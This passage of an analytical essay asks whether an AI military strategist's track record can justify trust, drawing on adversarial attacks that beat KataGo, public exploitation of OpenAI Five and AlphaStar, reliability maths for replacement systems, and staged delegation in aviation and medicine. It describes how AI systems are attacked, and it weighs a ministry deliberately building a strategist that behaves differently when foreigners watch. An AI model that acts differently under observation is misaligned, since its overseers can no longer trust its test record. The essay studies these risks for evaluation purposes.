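Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, ask when states show rivals their secret military capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy hears about it, but a capability that depends on a weakness the enemy could fix may stop working altogether. A state can use such a capability to deter rivals only by revealing it, which may make it useless.

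In International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long explains that whether a state should reveal or hide a capability depends mainly on how unique it is and how easily the opponent can fix the weakness it exploits. A state can safely reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and the opponent would need years to respond, but it should hide one that has no substitute and that the opponent could quickly counter. Revealing also works best in peacetime, because in a crisis the opponent may back down, fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later.

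Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, which gave it a rare way to get warning of a major war. It kept this capability secret because it expected the Soviets to counter it easily if they knew. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed it to them. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines close to home, where other forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. By the 1980s they were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines whatever they learned, and admirals began to discuss the capability in public.

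By these standards, a ministry should hide most of what would make an AI strategist valuable. An opponent that learns from a test that a beach is unguarded can move a brigade there in days, and a state with only one AI strategist has no substitute for it. The ministry could more safely reveal that its system plans in minutes instead of days, because rivals can't counter that by moving troops.

### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

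Researchers have studied flaws in a system's own play most thoroughly in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program through repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program could get the copy's response to any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but had no access to the internal workings of its neural network. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

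The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. An AI strategist might give an equally high chance of success to a plan that was about to fail.

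People could copy the method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which is an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

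KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions where the trick was already under way. A version trained this way won all 50 test games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version when that version was set to search more.

Later defences fared little better. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

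- More training on the dangerous positions. One new attacker still won 56% of its games against KataGo's version of May 2024 at a high search setting. Another beat an earlier version with a completely different trick.
- Nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender rarely lost to attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of its games when the defender searched little. It won only 4% when the defender searched more, though the attacker from the last round still won 42% at a much higher setting.
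- A different kind of neural network. It lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did increase the resources needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes few resources. But a wartime enemy would change its attack.

An enemy watching five exercises would learn far less than these attackers, because the attackers could query a copy of their victim as often as they liked. An enemy would have similar access only if it stole the strategist or the ministry had built the strategist on a model anyone can buy. The Marine planners in Japan used such a model, Claude Sonnet. Even with a copy, the enemy would need a way to tell which attacks would work in a real war. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

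Newer research suggests the problem extends beyond Go. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The study ran this test only once for each defence, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that two strategists with equal records might differ greatly in how easily an enemy could exploit them.

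Such weaknesses may also become easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations a system handles badly, without first training an attacker. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) used automated search on players of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and found one that relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. This habit may cause no trouble until the other cook moves counterclockwise. Training players against weaknesses found this way made them more robust, although only in small games.

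### Letting the public attack, and hiding from it

OpenAI deliberately tested its system OpenAI Five for exploitable weaknesses. The system played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, and beat the world champions in April 2019. Days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days. That figure includes as wins 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, and without those games it is 99.0%.

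Only 29 teams beat OpenAI Five, which lost 42 games in total. One team won ten of those games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten wins came in a row and that the team consistently used split-pushing, in which players attack in several places at once instead of fighting as a group. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Since OpenAI Five also relied heavily on large group battles, this team had probably found a real weakness.

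Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had catalogued the system's weaknesses but found no exploit that was easy to carry out. This is reassuring about the average opponent, but a state at war faces one particular enemy, which might resemble the team that won ten times.

According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, won ten games against two professionals in December 2018, and DeepMind kept the results secret. In a live match the next month, one of the two, known as MaNa, exploited the program's poor handling of its units and won. The version he beat also had a more restricted view of the map than the earlier one, so his experience against AlphaStar may not fully explain his win.

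DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously in public ranked games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players. After 50 games, some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings showed actions that would be very hard for a human. DeepMind began switching accounts to keep AlphaStar's identity secret.

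The anonymous games fairly measured how well AlphaStar played against people who had not prepared for it. OpenAI's test came closer to showing what happens when opponents know what they face and can try again. A wartime enemy would prepare too, so a record against unsuspecting opponents would probably overstate how well an AI strategist would do in war. AlphaStar's accounts also show that opponents may identify a system from its routine, such as how often it acts, before they understand how it plays.

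### Plans that lose nothing by being known

Game theory offers a way to make watching useless. Suppose the attacker in the occupied province can land on the coast or advance inland to cut the railway, and the defender can use its reserve to protect only one of them. The attacker's chances of success might be as follows (illustrative figures):

| | Reserve on the coast | Reserve on the railway |
|---|---|---|
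| Landing | 20% | 80% |
| Inland advance | 60% | 40% |

If the attacker always advances inland and the defender knows this, the defender guards the railway and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the attacker always lands, the defender guards the coast and the attack succeeds only 20% of the time. If the attacker instead chooses at random, landing with probability p, its chance of success is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) when the reserve is on the coast and 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) when it is on the railway. Both are 50% when p is 1/4.

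An attacker that lands a quarter of the time therefore succeeds half the time wherever the defender puts its reserve, so the defender gains nothing by knowing how often the attacker lands. This mix of landing and advancing is an equilibrium mixed strategy. Every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses, has one. But the attacker has to keep each particular choice secret. If the defender learns it each time, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time when it lands and 40% when it advances, or 35% on average.

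A planner's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows its strategy can gain compared with equilibrium play. If the planner lands half the time instead of a quarter, the defender can keep its reserve on the coast and cut the planner's success rate from 50% to 40%, so the planner's exploitability is ten percentage points. An opponent would have to observe about 21 choices to tell those two landing rates apart, by the same standard as the earlier test for 70% and 50% winners. It could learn an unvarying habit from far fewer choices.

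A real strategist may not play an equilibrium. War isn't zero-sum, since both sides lose if it escalates and both may gain from a settlement. Other countries may join in. Nobody knows the true numbers in the table, and a planner with the wrong numbers will choose the wrong odds. A government might also refuse to let chance decide whether thousands of soldiers make a landing.

Even without these problems, the calculation is too large. Wang and colleagues point out that perfect play is beyond any computer in a game as complex as Go, so KataGo had to have weaknesses. An idealised program that learned by playing against itself would reach an equilibrium, but KataGo learned largely that way and still lost to the ring attack. Researchers have found approximate equilibria for poker and Stratego, but those games have fixed rules, and a campaign planner would have no such rules to learn from.

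### The price of each exercise

Suppose that each exercise an opponent observes gives it a 10% chance of finding a counter to the strategist, and that the strategist fails 80% of the time against an opponent that has one. The chance that the opponent has found a counter after n exercises is 1 − 0.9^n. The zero-failure bound falls as the strategist keeps winning, but it applies only to opponents without a counter. The last column gives the overall chance of failure, assuming that the failure rate against opponents without a counter equals the bound.

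| Exercises won, all observed | Chance that the opponent has a counter | Zero-failure bound | Combined risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 94% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 14% | 72% |

The combined risk is lowest after six or seven exercises, at about 58%, and each further win raises it. If the opponent's chance of finding a counter were 1% per exercise instead, the risk would keep falling until about the 20th, when it would reach 26%. The best number of exercises therefore depends on that chance, which nobody knows, and some exercises may reveal far more than others.

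The ministry probably couldn't tell from its exercise results when a foreign state had found a way to beat the strategist. Its own officers play the enemy, and they don't know what a foreign observer has worked out, so the strategist's record could remain perfect. The foreign state would also have good reason to keep quiet. Its counter may be impossible to replace and easy for the ministry to defend against once known, and Green and Long's reasoning implies that a state should hide such a capability until war.

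### Testing without showing everything

The ministry could keep every test inside a closed simulation. An opponent would then learn nothing without a spy, but the evidence would be only as good as the simulator, however many times the strategist won. Secrecy also limits practice. Holmes (2020) warns in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, that a weapon kept completely secret tends to perform poorly if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. A staff that had never carried out one of the strategist's plans would face the same problem.

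A better option is a red team, a group that attacks its own side's system, with full access to a copy. The team could look for flaws, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, and the ministry could fix them. But if the team found none, that would show only that its methods and budget were not enough to find any. In Tseng and colleagues' repeated rounds of attack and defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The red team would also need vast numbers of practice campaigns, which only a simulator can provide, so it might find flaws in the simulator rather than in the system. Each repair would also make the system slightly different from the one that earned the record.

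A ministry could also try to deceive foreign observers. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how, according to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017). A ministry could similarly have its strategist use decoy behaviour in exercises that foreigners might watch and plan differently in war. Wins in those exercises would then be weak evidence about its wartime plans. The ministry would also be deliberately creating a system that behaves differently under observation, a possibility that is already one of the main reasons to distrust wargame results.

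Finally, it could test one version openly and hold back another for war. The test evidence would apply to the reserve version only as far as the two were alike, and a reserve different enough to lose much of that evidence might still share the tested version's weaknesses. The attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two separately developed programs, without any training against them. People who had learned the attack adapted it and beat both.

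### The case for openness

Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a strategist can't deter rivals who don't know it exists. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, said in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* argues that revealing a new capability in a crisis can substitute for military action or reduce the risk when two sides are threatening each other. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that partial disclosure may lead rivals to waste money on defences against a capability they only partly understand.

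Long considers the American publicity about submarines in the 1980s fairly effective, but its effect is hard to isolate. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 should already have led the Soviets to expect attacks on their missile submarines. The later publicity may have mattered more as evidence that the United States could carry out such attacks.

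A state would find it harder to demonstrate an AI strategist than a weapon. Holmes suggests showing what a weapon can do while hiding its technical details, so a ministry might announce that its system had beaten experienced officers without publishing the plans. But rivals could dismiss the announcement as a bluff, or suspect that the ministry had chosen weak officers. To convince them, it might have to let outsiders choose the scenario and play against the system, which would give them a chance to learn how to beat it.

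Such a contest would also give the ministry itself much better evidence, since the players would look for weaknesses that its own officers might miss. But surviving one wouldn't prove the strategist safe. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weakness before they trained a program to look for it.

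## How quickly does a track record go out of date?

A track record shows how one planner performed with certain weapons against certain enemies, and all of these can change before the next war. The enemy may learn to counter what worked, new technology may change how everyone fights, and the ministry may replace the AI strategist.

### Success that undermines itself

In *Strategy*, a talk on his book of the same name, the American strategist Edward Luttwak (2002) contrasts war with business. A firm with a good product does better by working harder and on a larger scale. But a commander who keeps repeating a winning formula will eventually collapse, Luttwak argues, because "your very victory evokes reactions". Neutral states start to fear him and change sides, and the enemies he has defeated find allies. Similarly, if someone invented an anti-tank weapon that nothing could counter, armies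 would give up tanks and the weapon would have no targets.

Reason's *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of Luttwak's book, retells his example of a general choosing between a wide paved road and a narrow rocky one. The bad road may be the better choice because the enemy is less likely to guard it, but only until the enemy expects the general to take it. Defense.info's *The Logic of War and Peace* (2020) reports Luttwak's view that a technological advance gives an advantage only briefly, until opponents counter it.

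If he is right, a winning record can show skill and still be a poor guide to the next war. Suppose each victory lowers a strategist's chance of winning the next campaign by five percentage points. After five wins, a strategist that started with an 80% chance of winning has a 55% chance in its sixth campaign, and one that started at 50% has a 25% chance. The better strategist is about 17 times as likely as the other to win five in a row, compared with 10.5 times if the odds stay fixed. A ministry that initially saw a 10% chance that it had the better strategist would raise that to 66% after five wins, compared with 54% under fixed odds. But its chance of winning the sixth campaign would be only 45%, compared with 66% under fixed odds.

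Antulio Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another*, rejects the idea that war has a paradoxical logic of its own. He thinks such paradoxes disappear once someone supplies a missing fact or corrects a false premise. He also doubts that opponents adapt easily, since change goes against their traditions too and may upset their relations with other rivals. China's army, for example, has modernised since the 1980s while keeping its basic doctrine of People's War, which relies on manpower and long but limited conflict. But he concedes that America's opponents don't need to change radically to find and attack its weak points.

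Luttwak and Echevarria may both be right about different things. States seldom change their whole way of fighting, but they can change a detail such as a radio frequency in an afternoon. An AI strategist's record of predicting an enemy's general strategy could therefore stay useful for decades, while its record with a particular method might be out of date within months.

### The radio beams of 1940 and 1941

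German bombers found British targets at night by following radio beams. In the first system, Knickebein, a ground station sent dots to one side of the course and dashes to the other. Where the two overlapped, the crew heard a steady tone and knew they were on course. A second beam crossed the first where the crew should drop their bombs.

In June 1940 a British aircraft found two of these beams crossing over the Rolls-Royce factory in Derby. The British first jammed the beams with modified medical equipment, then transmitted dots of their own, so that German crews heard the steady tone in the wrong places. Some crews got so lost that they landed at British airfields.

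The Germans also had a more accurate system, X-Gerät, which released the bombs automatically. British jammers failed against it because they sent a tone of 1,500 hertz and the German receivers accepted only 2,000. On 6 November an aircraft carrying the equipment crashed on the English coast, and engineers discovered the mistake. The discovery came too late to protect Coventry, where a raid on 14 November almost destroyed the city centre. But the corrected jammers were in use when bombers attacked Birmingham on 19 November, 13 days after the crash.

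The third system, Y-Gerät, was useless almost from its first day. It used a signal that the aircraft sent back to the ground to measure the bomber's distance. British scientists had guessed how it worked and were ready to jam it with the BBC's idle television transmitter, which covered the right frequency. They started at low power and increased it over several nights. German aircrews blamed the ground stations for the bad signals, and their operators blamed loose connections in the aircraft.

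By then the British had learned how German engineers approached the problem as well as how each device worked, so Knickebein's early success did not show how long its successors would work. The Germans also took a long time to realise that anyone was interfering with Y-Gerät. A ministry could similarly mistake an enemy's countermeasures against its AI strategist for bad luck or faulty equipment, especially if it had only a few results to judge from.

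### Guided shells and drones in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself by GPS. DOT&E reported in 2014 that the shell was 97% reliable in operational testing, against a requirement of 90%. It did well at first in Ukraine. Its accuracy then fell sharply as Russian forces adapted their defences, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Japan Times (2024).

A confidential Ukrainian study examined nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. It found that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to the Kyiv Post. If the rate fell by the same proportion each month, it halved about every 2.2 months (7 × ln 2 / ln(55/6)). A commander who still relied on January's results in August would have expected about nine times as many hits as he got. Ukraine stopped using the shells that year, according to a Washington Post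 account reprinted in the Sun Journal.

The data for the later months were incomplete, so the rate of decline is approximate. The 97% also can't be compared with the hit rates, because a shell can work reliably and still miss. But RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents suggesting that jamming also reduced the accuracy of GPS-guided bombs.

Small drones have probably gone through even faster cycles. Jammers blocked their radio links, manufacturers changed the frequencies, and jammers then blocked the new ones. In 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't stop. Ukraine built its own, and both sides hung nets over roads to catch them. Soldiers and manufacturers often say that a new method works for a few weeks or months before the other side counters it. These are estimates, not measurements, and a counter may take much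 longer to spread along the whole front.

### When war changes for everyone

A record can also go out of date even if no enemy has studied it. In 1917, after a disastrous offensive, General Philippe Pétain limited the French army to attacks with modest objectives behind massive artillery fire. At La Malmaison that October, the French took their objectives within days and captured more than 11,000 prisoners. France was on the winning side a year later, so its officers had good reasons to build their post-war doctrine around firepower and careful preparation.

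Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985) describes the French army's doctrine of methodical battle. Senior commanders kept tight control, and the infantry advanced a short distance, then waited for the artillery to move up. When the army revised its doctrine in 1936, it discussed modern tanks and aircraft but decided that the principles it had adopted in 1921 still held.

In May 1940, French commanders expected the Germans to take a long time to cross the Meuse because they assumed the attackers would first have to bring up heavy guns. German aircraft did much of the bombardment instead. The French prepared a counter-attack near Sedan for the night of the crossing, but it didn't start until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing the river.

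The record of 1918 still had some value in 1940. On 14 and 15 May, French infantry and artillery held off two German armoured divisions that attacked them head-on at Gembloux in Belgium. The doctrine still worked for that kind of battle, but it was too slow for the one at Sedan. France had not fought a comparable army since 1918, so its officers had not been forced to learn which battles the doctrine no longer suited.

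A track record can go out of date without a change in technology. Echevarria describes how the Israeli army shifted its training towards low-intensity conflict before 2006, then needed conventional skills to fight Hezbollah in Lebanon.

### How much evidence can accumulate

The evidence half-life is the time after which a past result counts half as much as a new one. If it is h years, a result that is t years old has a weight of 2^(−t/h). Adding up that weight over all future years gives h / ln 2, so each result is worth about 1.44 × h years at full weight. If usable campaigns arrive at a rate of r per year, the record is worth, on average over the long run,

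r × h / ln 2 campaigns.

With one campaign every five years and a half-life of three years (illustrative figures), the effective number of campaigns in the record averages 0.2 × 3 / 0.693, or 0.87, over the long run. If the campaigns are evenly spaced, it peaks at about 1.46 just after each one and falls to 0.46 just before the next. Even at the peak, the zero-failure bound for a perfect record is 87%, and further wins at the same rate won't lower it.

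The table shows the average for other rates and half-lives. Two months is roughly how quickly the hit rate of the guided shells halved.

| Usable results | Half-life of 2 months | Half-life of 3 years | Half-life of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 0.05 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| One a year | 0.24 | 4.3 | 29 |
| 100 a year | 24 | 433 | 2,885 |

Real campaigns provide far fewer than the 37 results needed to tell a strategist who wins 70% of the time from one who wins 50%. Wargames or replays might provide 100 results a year, but even that would be too few if the half-life were two months.

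Nobody knows the half-life in advance, and it differs between parts of a plan. A ship's rate of fuel use may stay the same for its whole service life, while the best way to avoid jamming may stop working within months. The formula also understates the danger of old results. It treats them as gradually losing value, but the French record did harm by making officers confident about the wrong thing.

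### Whose record is it?

The US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ordered its AI office on 9 January to arrange for the latest AI models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that deadline is to be a primary criterion for buying models. In the same memorandum, the department called for AI agents to support decisions ranging from campaign planning to attacks on individual targets.

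Suppose a ministry replaces its AI strategist with a new version every four months and fights one campaign every five years (illustrative figures). Only about one version in 15 would plan a campaign. If the campaign lasted a year, the version that planned it would probably be replaced before anyone knew the outcome.

The department wants to push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". That makes sense after Excalibur, since a new version may lack the habits an enemy has studied, though it may also keep them. People who had learned to beat KataGo adapted the trick to other Go programs. Frequent updates therefore make the track record less relevant without necessarily removing the weakness.

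Engineers face a similar problem when they replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much of the old software's record its replacement can inherit. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability p, and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. The most pessimistic possibility that fits these beliefs is that the new system is exactly as good as the old one with probability c, and otherwise always fails. Its expected chance of failure is then

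1 − c × (1 − p).

If the old strategist lost 20% of its campaigns and the ministry is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the new one's worst-case chance of losing a campaign is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. A few wins lower this figure a lot, because they soon rule out a system that always fails. If the new strategist wins its first five campaigns, the figure falls to about 21%. It can never fall below 20%, because the ministry has claimed only that the new strategist is no worse than the old one.

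That example assumes that the ministry knows how good the old strategist was. In the earlier example, the ministry was only 54% confident after five wins that its strategist would win 80% of the time. If it is 90% confident that the replacement is no worse, the chance that both beliefs are true could be as low as 0.54 + 0.9 − 1 = 44%. If the ministry assumes nothing else, the worst-case chance of failure is 1 − 0.44 × 0.8, or 65%. A short record therefore gives little assurance about a replacement, even one that is probably no worse.

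Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. An assessor who is certain that a new system is better than the old one might start with her beliefs about the old one and update them as the new one succeeds, but this can make her overconfident. Suppose the old strategist had a 54% chance of being one that wins 80% of its campaigns, and otherwise won 50%. If the ministry gives the new strategist the same odds and it wins five campaigns in a row, the ministry becomes 92% sure that it is an 80% winner. But the developer may have improved the weaker version only slightly, from 50% to 65%. The new strategist would still be at least as good as the old one in either case, but a 65% winner is much more likely than a 50% winner to win five in a row, so the ministry should be only 77% sure.

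The value of c has to come from evidence too. For a bug fix in ordinary software, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% could be a conservative choice, since programmers more often improve a program than make it worse. A new language model usually differs from the old one by much more than a bug fix. Two Google models in Chupilkin's study of decisions about war, for instance, reacted very differently to the same sentence about testing. A ministry could run the old and new versions on the same problems and have experts examine every plan that differed. Thirty days leaves little time for this, and the memorandum calls for removing obstacles to rapid fielding in several areas, including testing and certification.

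The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. The first Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial guidance system, including software that had worked well. In June 1996 the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for that software to handle, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its flight. For an unchanged AI strategist, c would be the ministry's confidence that the next war will be no harder than the last, even though an enemy who has studied the last war will be trying to make the next one harder.

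### What lasts, and the skill of adapting

Some knowledge of war does last. Luttwak says a good account of war's underlying phenomena needs no updating, and he should be able to write it in terms of 18th-century weapons. A member of his audience replied that the ideas matched principles such as surprise and manoeuvre, which he had studied at West Point four decades earlier. The US Navy's lessons about distance and repair docks also still held after the aircraft carrier arrived. If an AI strategist has shown that it never plans beyond its supplies, that part of its record may stay relevant for a long time.

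But competent staffs already know the lasting principles, so following them does little to distinguish one strategist from another. Every staff tries to achieve surprise, for example, and the hard part is finding a new way to do it after the enemy has seen the old one.

A ministry could instead measure how quickly a strategist adapts. Luttwak observes that the great commanders introduced some innovation and moved a little faster than everyone else. The ability to adapt may stay useful longer than any particular weapon, and a war offers many chances to observe it. If the enemy produced an effective counter every month, three years of war would provide 36 tests.

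Fast adaptation is hard to credit to a planner, though. The British corrected their jammers in 13 days partly because a German aircraft happened to crash on their coast, and many adaptations depend more on factories than on planning. Fast adaptation may also come too late. In 1940 the French took about three weeks to replace their thin defensive line with strongpoints in depth. They resisted much harder when the Germans attacked again on the Somme on 5 June, but they had already lost many of their best divisions in Belgium.

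Wargames could separate the strategist's contribution from these other influences. Halfway through a game, the enemy would change its methods without warning, and the testers would record how many moves the strategist needed to notice and recover, and what it lost in the meantime. For comparison, a human staff would face the same change with the same forces. The testers would need a different surprise each time, or the strategist could learn to expect it. They would also have to repeat the games for each new version, since a replacement might plan better but be slower to notice that its plan had stopped working. The Department of War's planned measures of deployment speed and cycle time could not replace such games, because a ministry can install new models every month even if none of them recovers quickly from a surprise.

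## Can success in small decisions justify trust in large ones?

Wars are rare, and records of them go out of date, but an AI strategist could make hundreds of smaller decisions in a year. A ministry could let it route supply convoys, then plan a raid, then a short blockade, widening its authority each time it did well. Aviation regulators and medical schools have practised this approach, called graduated delegation, for decades, and the US Air Force has used it to put AI into a fighter.

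### Twin-engine aircraft over the ocean

An aircraft with two engines can fly on one, but it has to land before the other fails too. The usual limit is 60 minutes' flying time on one engine from an adequate airport, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still uses this as its threshold in *AC 120-42B* (2008). The limit made many direct ocean routes impossible. In 1985 the FAA began to allow longer distances under a programme called ETOPS, which it describes as carefully controlled and monitored (FAA, 2003). It soon allowed 120 minutes, and in 1988, 180.

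FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the criteria. A manufacturer that relies on service experience must normally show that the world fleet with the same combination of aircraft and engine has run for at least 250,000 engine-hours. In-flight engine shutdowns must also have been rare enough over the previous 12 months. The last column below adds the chance that the remaining engine fails during the longest diversion, assuming engines fail independently.

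| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Over 180 minutes (300 assumed) | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |

The required reliability rises faster than the diversion time, so longer diversions don't add to the risk of losing both engines. The FAA can calculate this risk because losing both engines consists of two single-engine shutdowns, which airlines see often enough to count. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, 250,000 hours would include about five. Nearly all shutdowns end in a safe landing, so the regulator can estimate the risk of a disaster before one happens.

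The manufacturer must also correct the cause of each shutdown, with some exceptions, and fly a test diversion with one engine off. Approval covers only a listed configuration and set of maintenance procedures. Because the shutdown rate is a 12-month average, successes stop counting after a year.

The assumption that engines fail independently can be wrong. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because a maintenance error had caused a fuel leak. The crew glided to the Azores and everyone survived. Counting engine shutdowns could not have revealed that danger. The FAA's criteria now also require a warning when too little fuel remains to reach the destination.

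### Doctors in training

Medical schools have no single failure rate to measure, so supervisors reduce their oversight one task at a time. In a widely used version of this approach, set out in 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate divided a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient or performing a particular operation. For each activity, a trainee first watches, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can come quickly, then alone, and finally supervises others.

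Supervisors watch the trainee treat different patients, and a committee usually makes the formal decisions. Besides skill, they consider whether she is honest about mistakes, works reliably and knows when to ask for help. A trainee who calls a senior surgeon before a case goes wrong can safely do work that an equally skilled but overconfident colleague could not.

An AI strategist would have to show that it can recognize its limits. The Go program KataGo failed to do so when it lost to the ring attack, usually rating its win as almost certain until near the end of the game. A ministry could test the strategist by including problems with no good solution among its tasks and counting how often the strategist reported that it had none.

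Removing appendixes successfully, however many times, does not by itself qualify a surgeon for heart surgery. Her teachers can also consider what they know about how skills develop in people, and they can question her about a case. Both kinds of evidence are less reliable for an AI system, which may do well at a hard task and badly at an easier one, and may give reasons that did not lead to its decision.

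### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

Air combat is the best military example of AI advancing by stages. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs fought one another in simulated F-16s. Heron Systems' program won, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Five wins are still consistent with a loss rate of up to 45%. The program was also given its opponent's exact position, and it favoured head-on gun attacks, which air forces forbid in training because they risk a collision.

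DARPA had planned to use small-scale aircraft next, but it skipped that stage and saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, programs from four developers flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results.

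In September 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16, but officials would not say who won. An officer quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* said the team increased the risk in stages, from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour, with the aircraft as close as 2,000 feet. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that two pilots monitored the systems and never had to take over. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) says they could disengage the AI without relying on its software.

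Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or about 5,000 per flight. Such changes are a good reason to test in stages, since each flight can show engineers what to correct. But they also mean that the 21 flights are not the record of one system. Even if one system had flown all 21 and the pilots had never needed to take over, the rate at which they would need to could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

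DARPA continued the demonstrations in 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, they inform the development of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of these uncrewed jets within a decade. The first two prototypes flew in August and October 2025. The jets have no cockpit, so they can't carry a pilot who could switch off the AI, the safeguard that made the X-62A flights acceptable.

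The dogfighting programs took three years to get from a simulator to a practice fight, although the task stayed the same and each fight lasted minutes. An AI strategist that moved from decisions about convoys to decisions about campaigns would face a new task as well as new conditions.

### Targeting in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The largest test of military AI so far came in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, inside the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It puts the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The paper takes the first figure from the Washington Post and the second from Pentagon data in Breaking Defense. The first figure counts targets and the second counts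 strikes, and a target may be struck several times or not at all.

Better evidence that such software saves labour comes from a US Army corps that had demonstrated Maven several years earlier. CSET reports that 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the campaign that AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

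None of these figures measures accuracy, and even perfect accuracy would be little evidence of skill at strategy. A targeting staff can check whether a building was a missile store and whether the bomb hit it, but every strike in the campaign depends on a strategist's judgement about whether destroying missile stores will make the enemy's government accept terms.

Statisticians have a formula for results that share a cause. If n results have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

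n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

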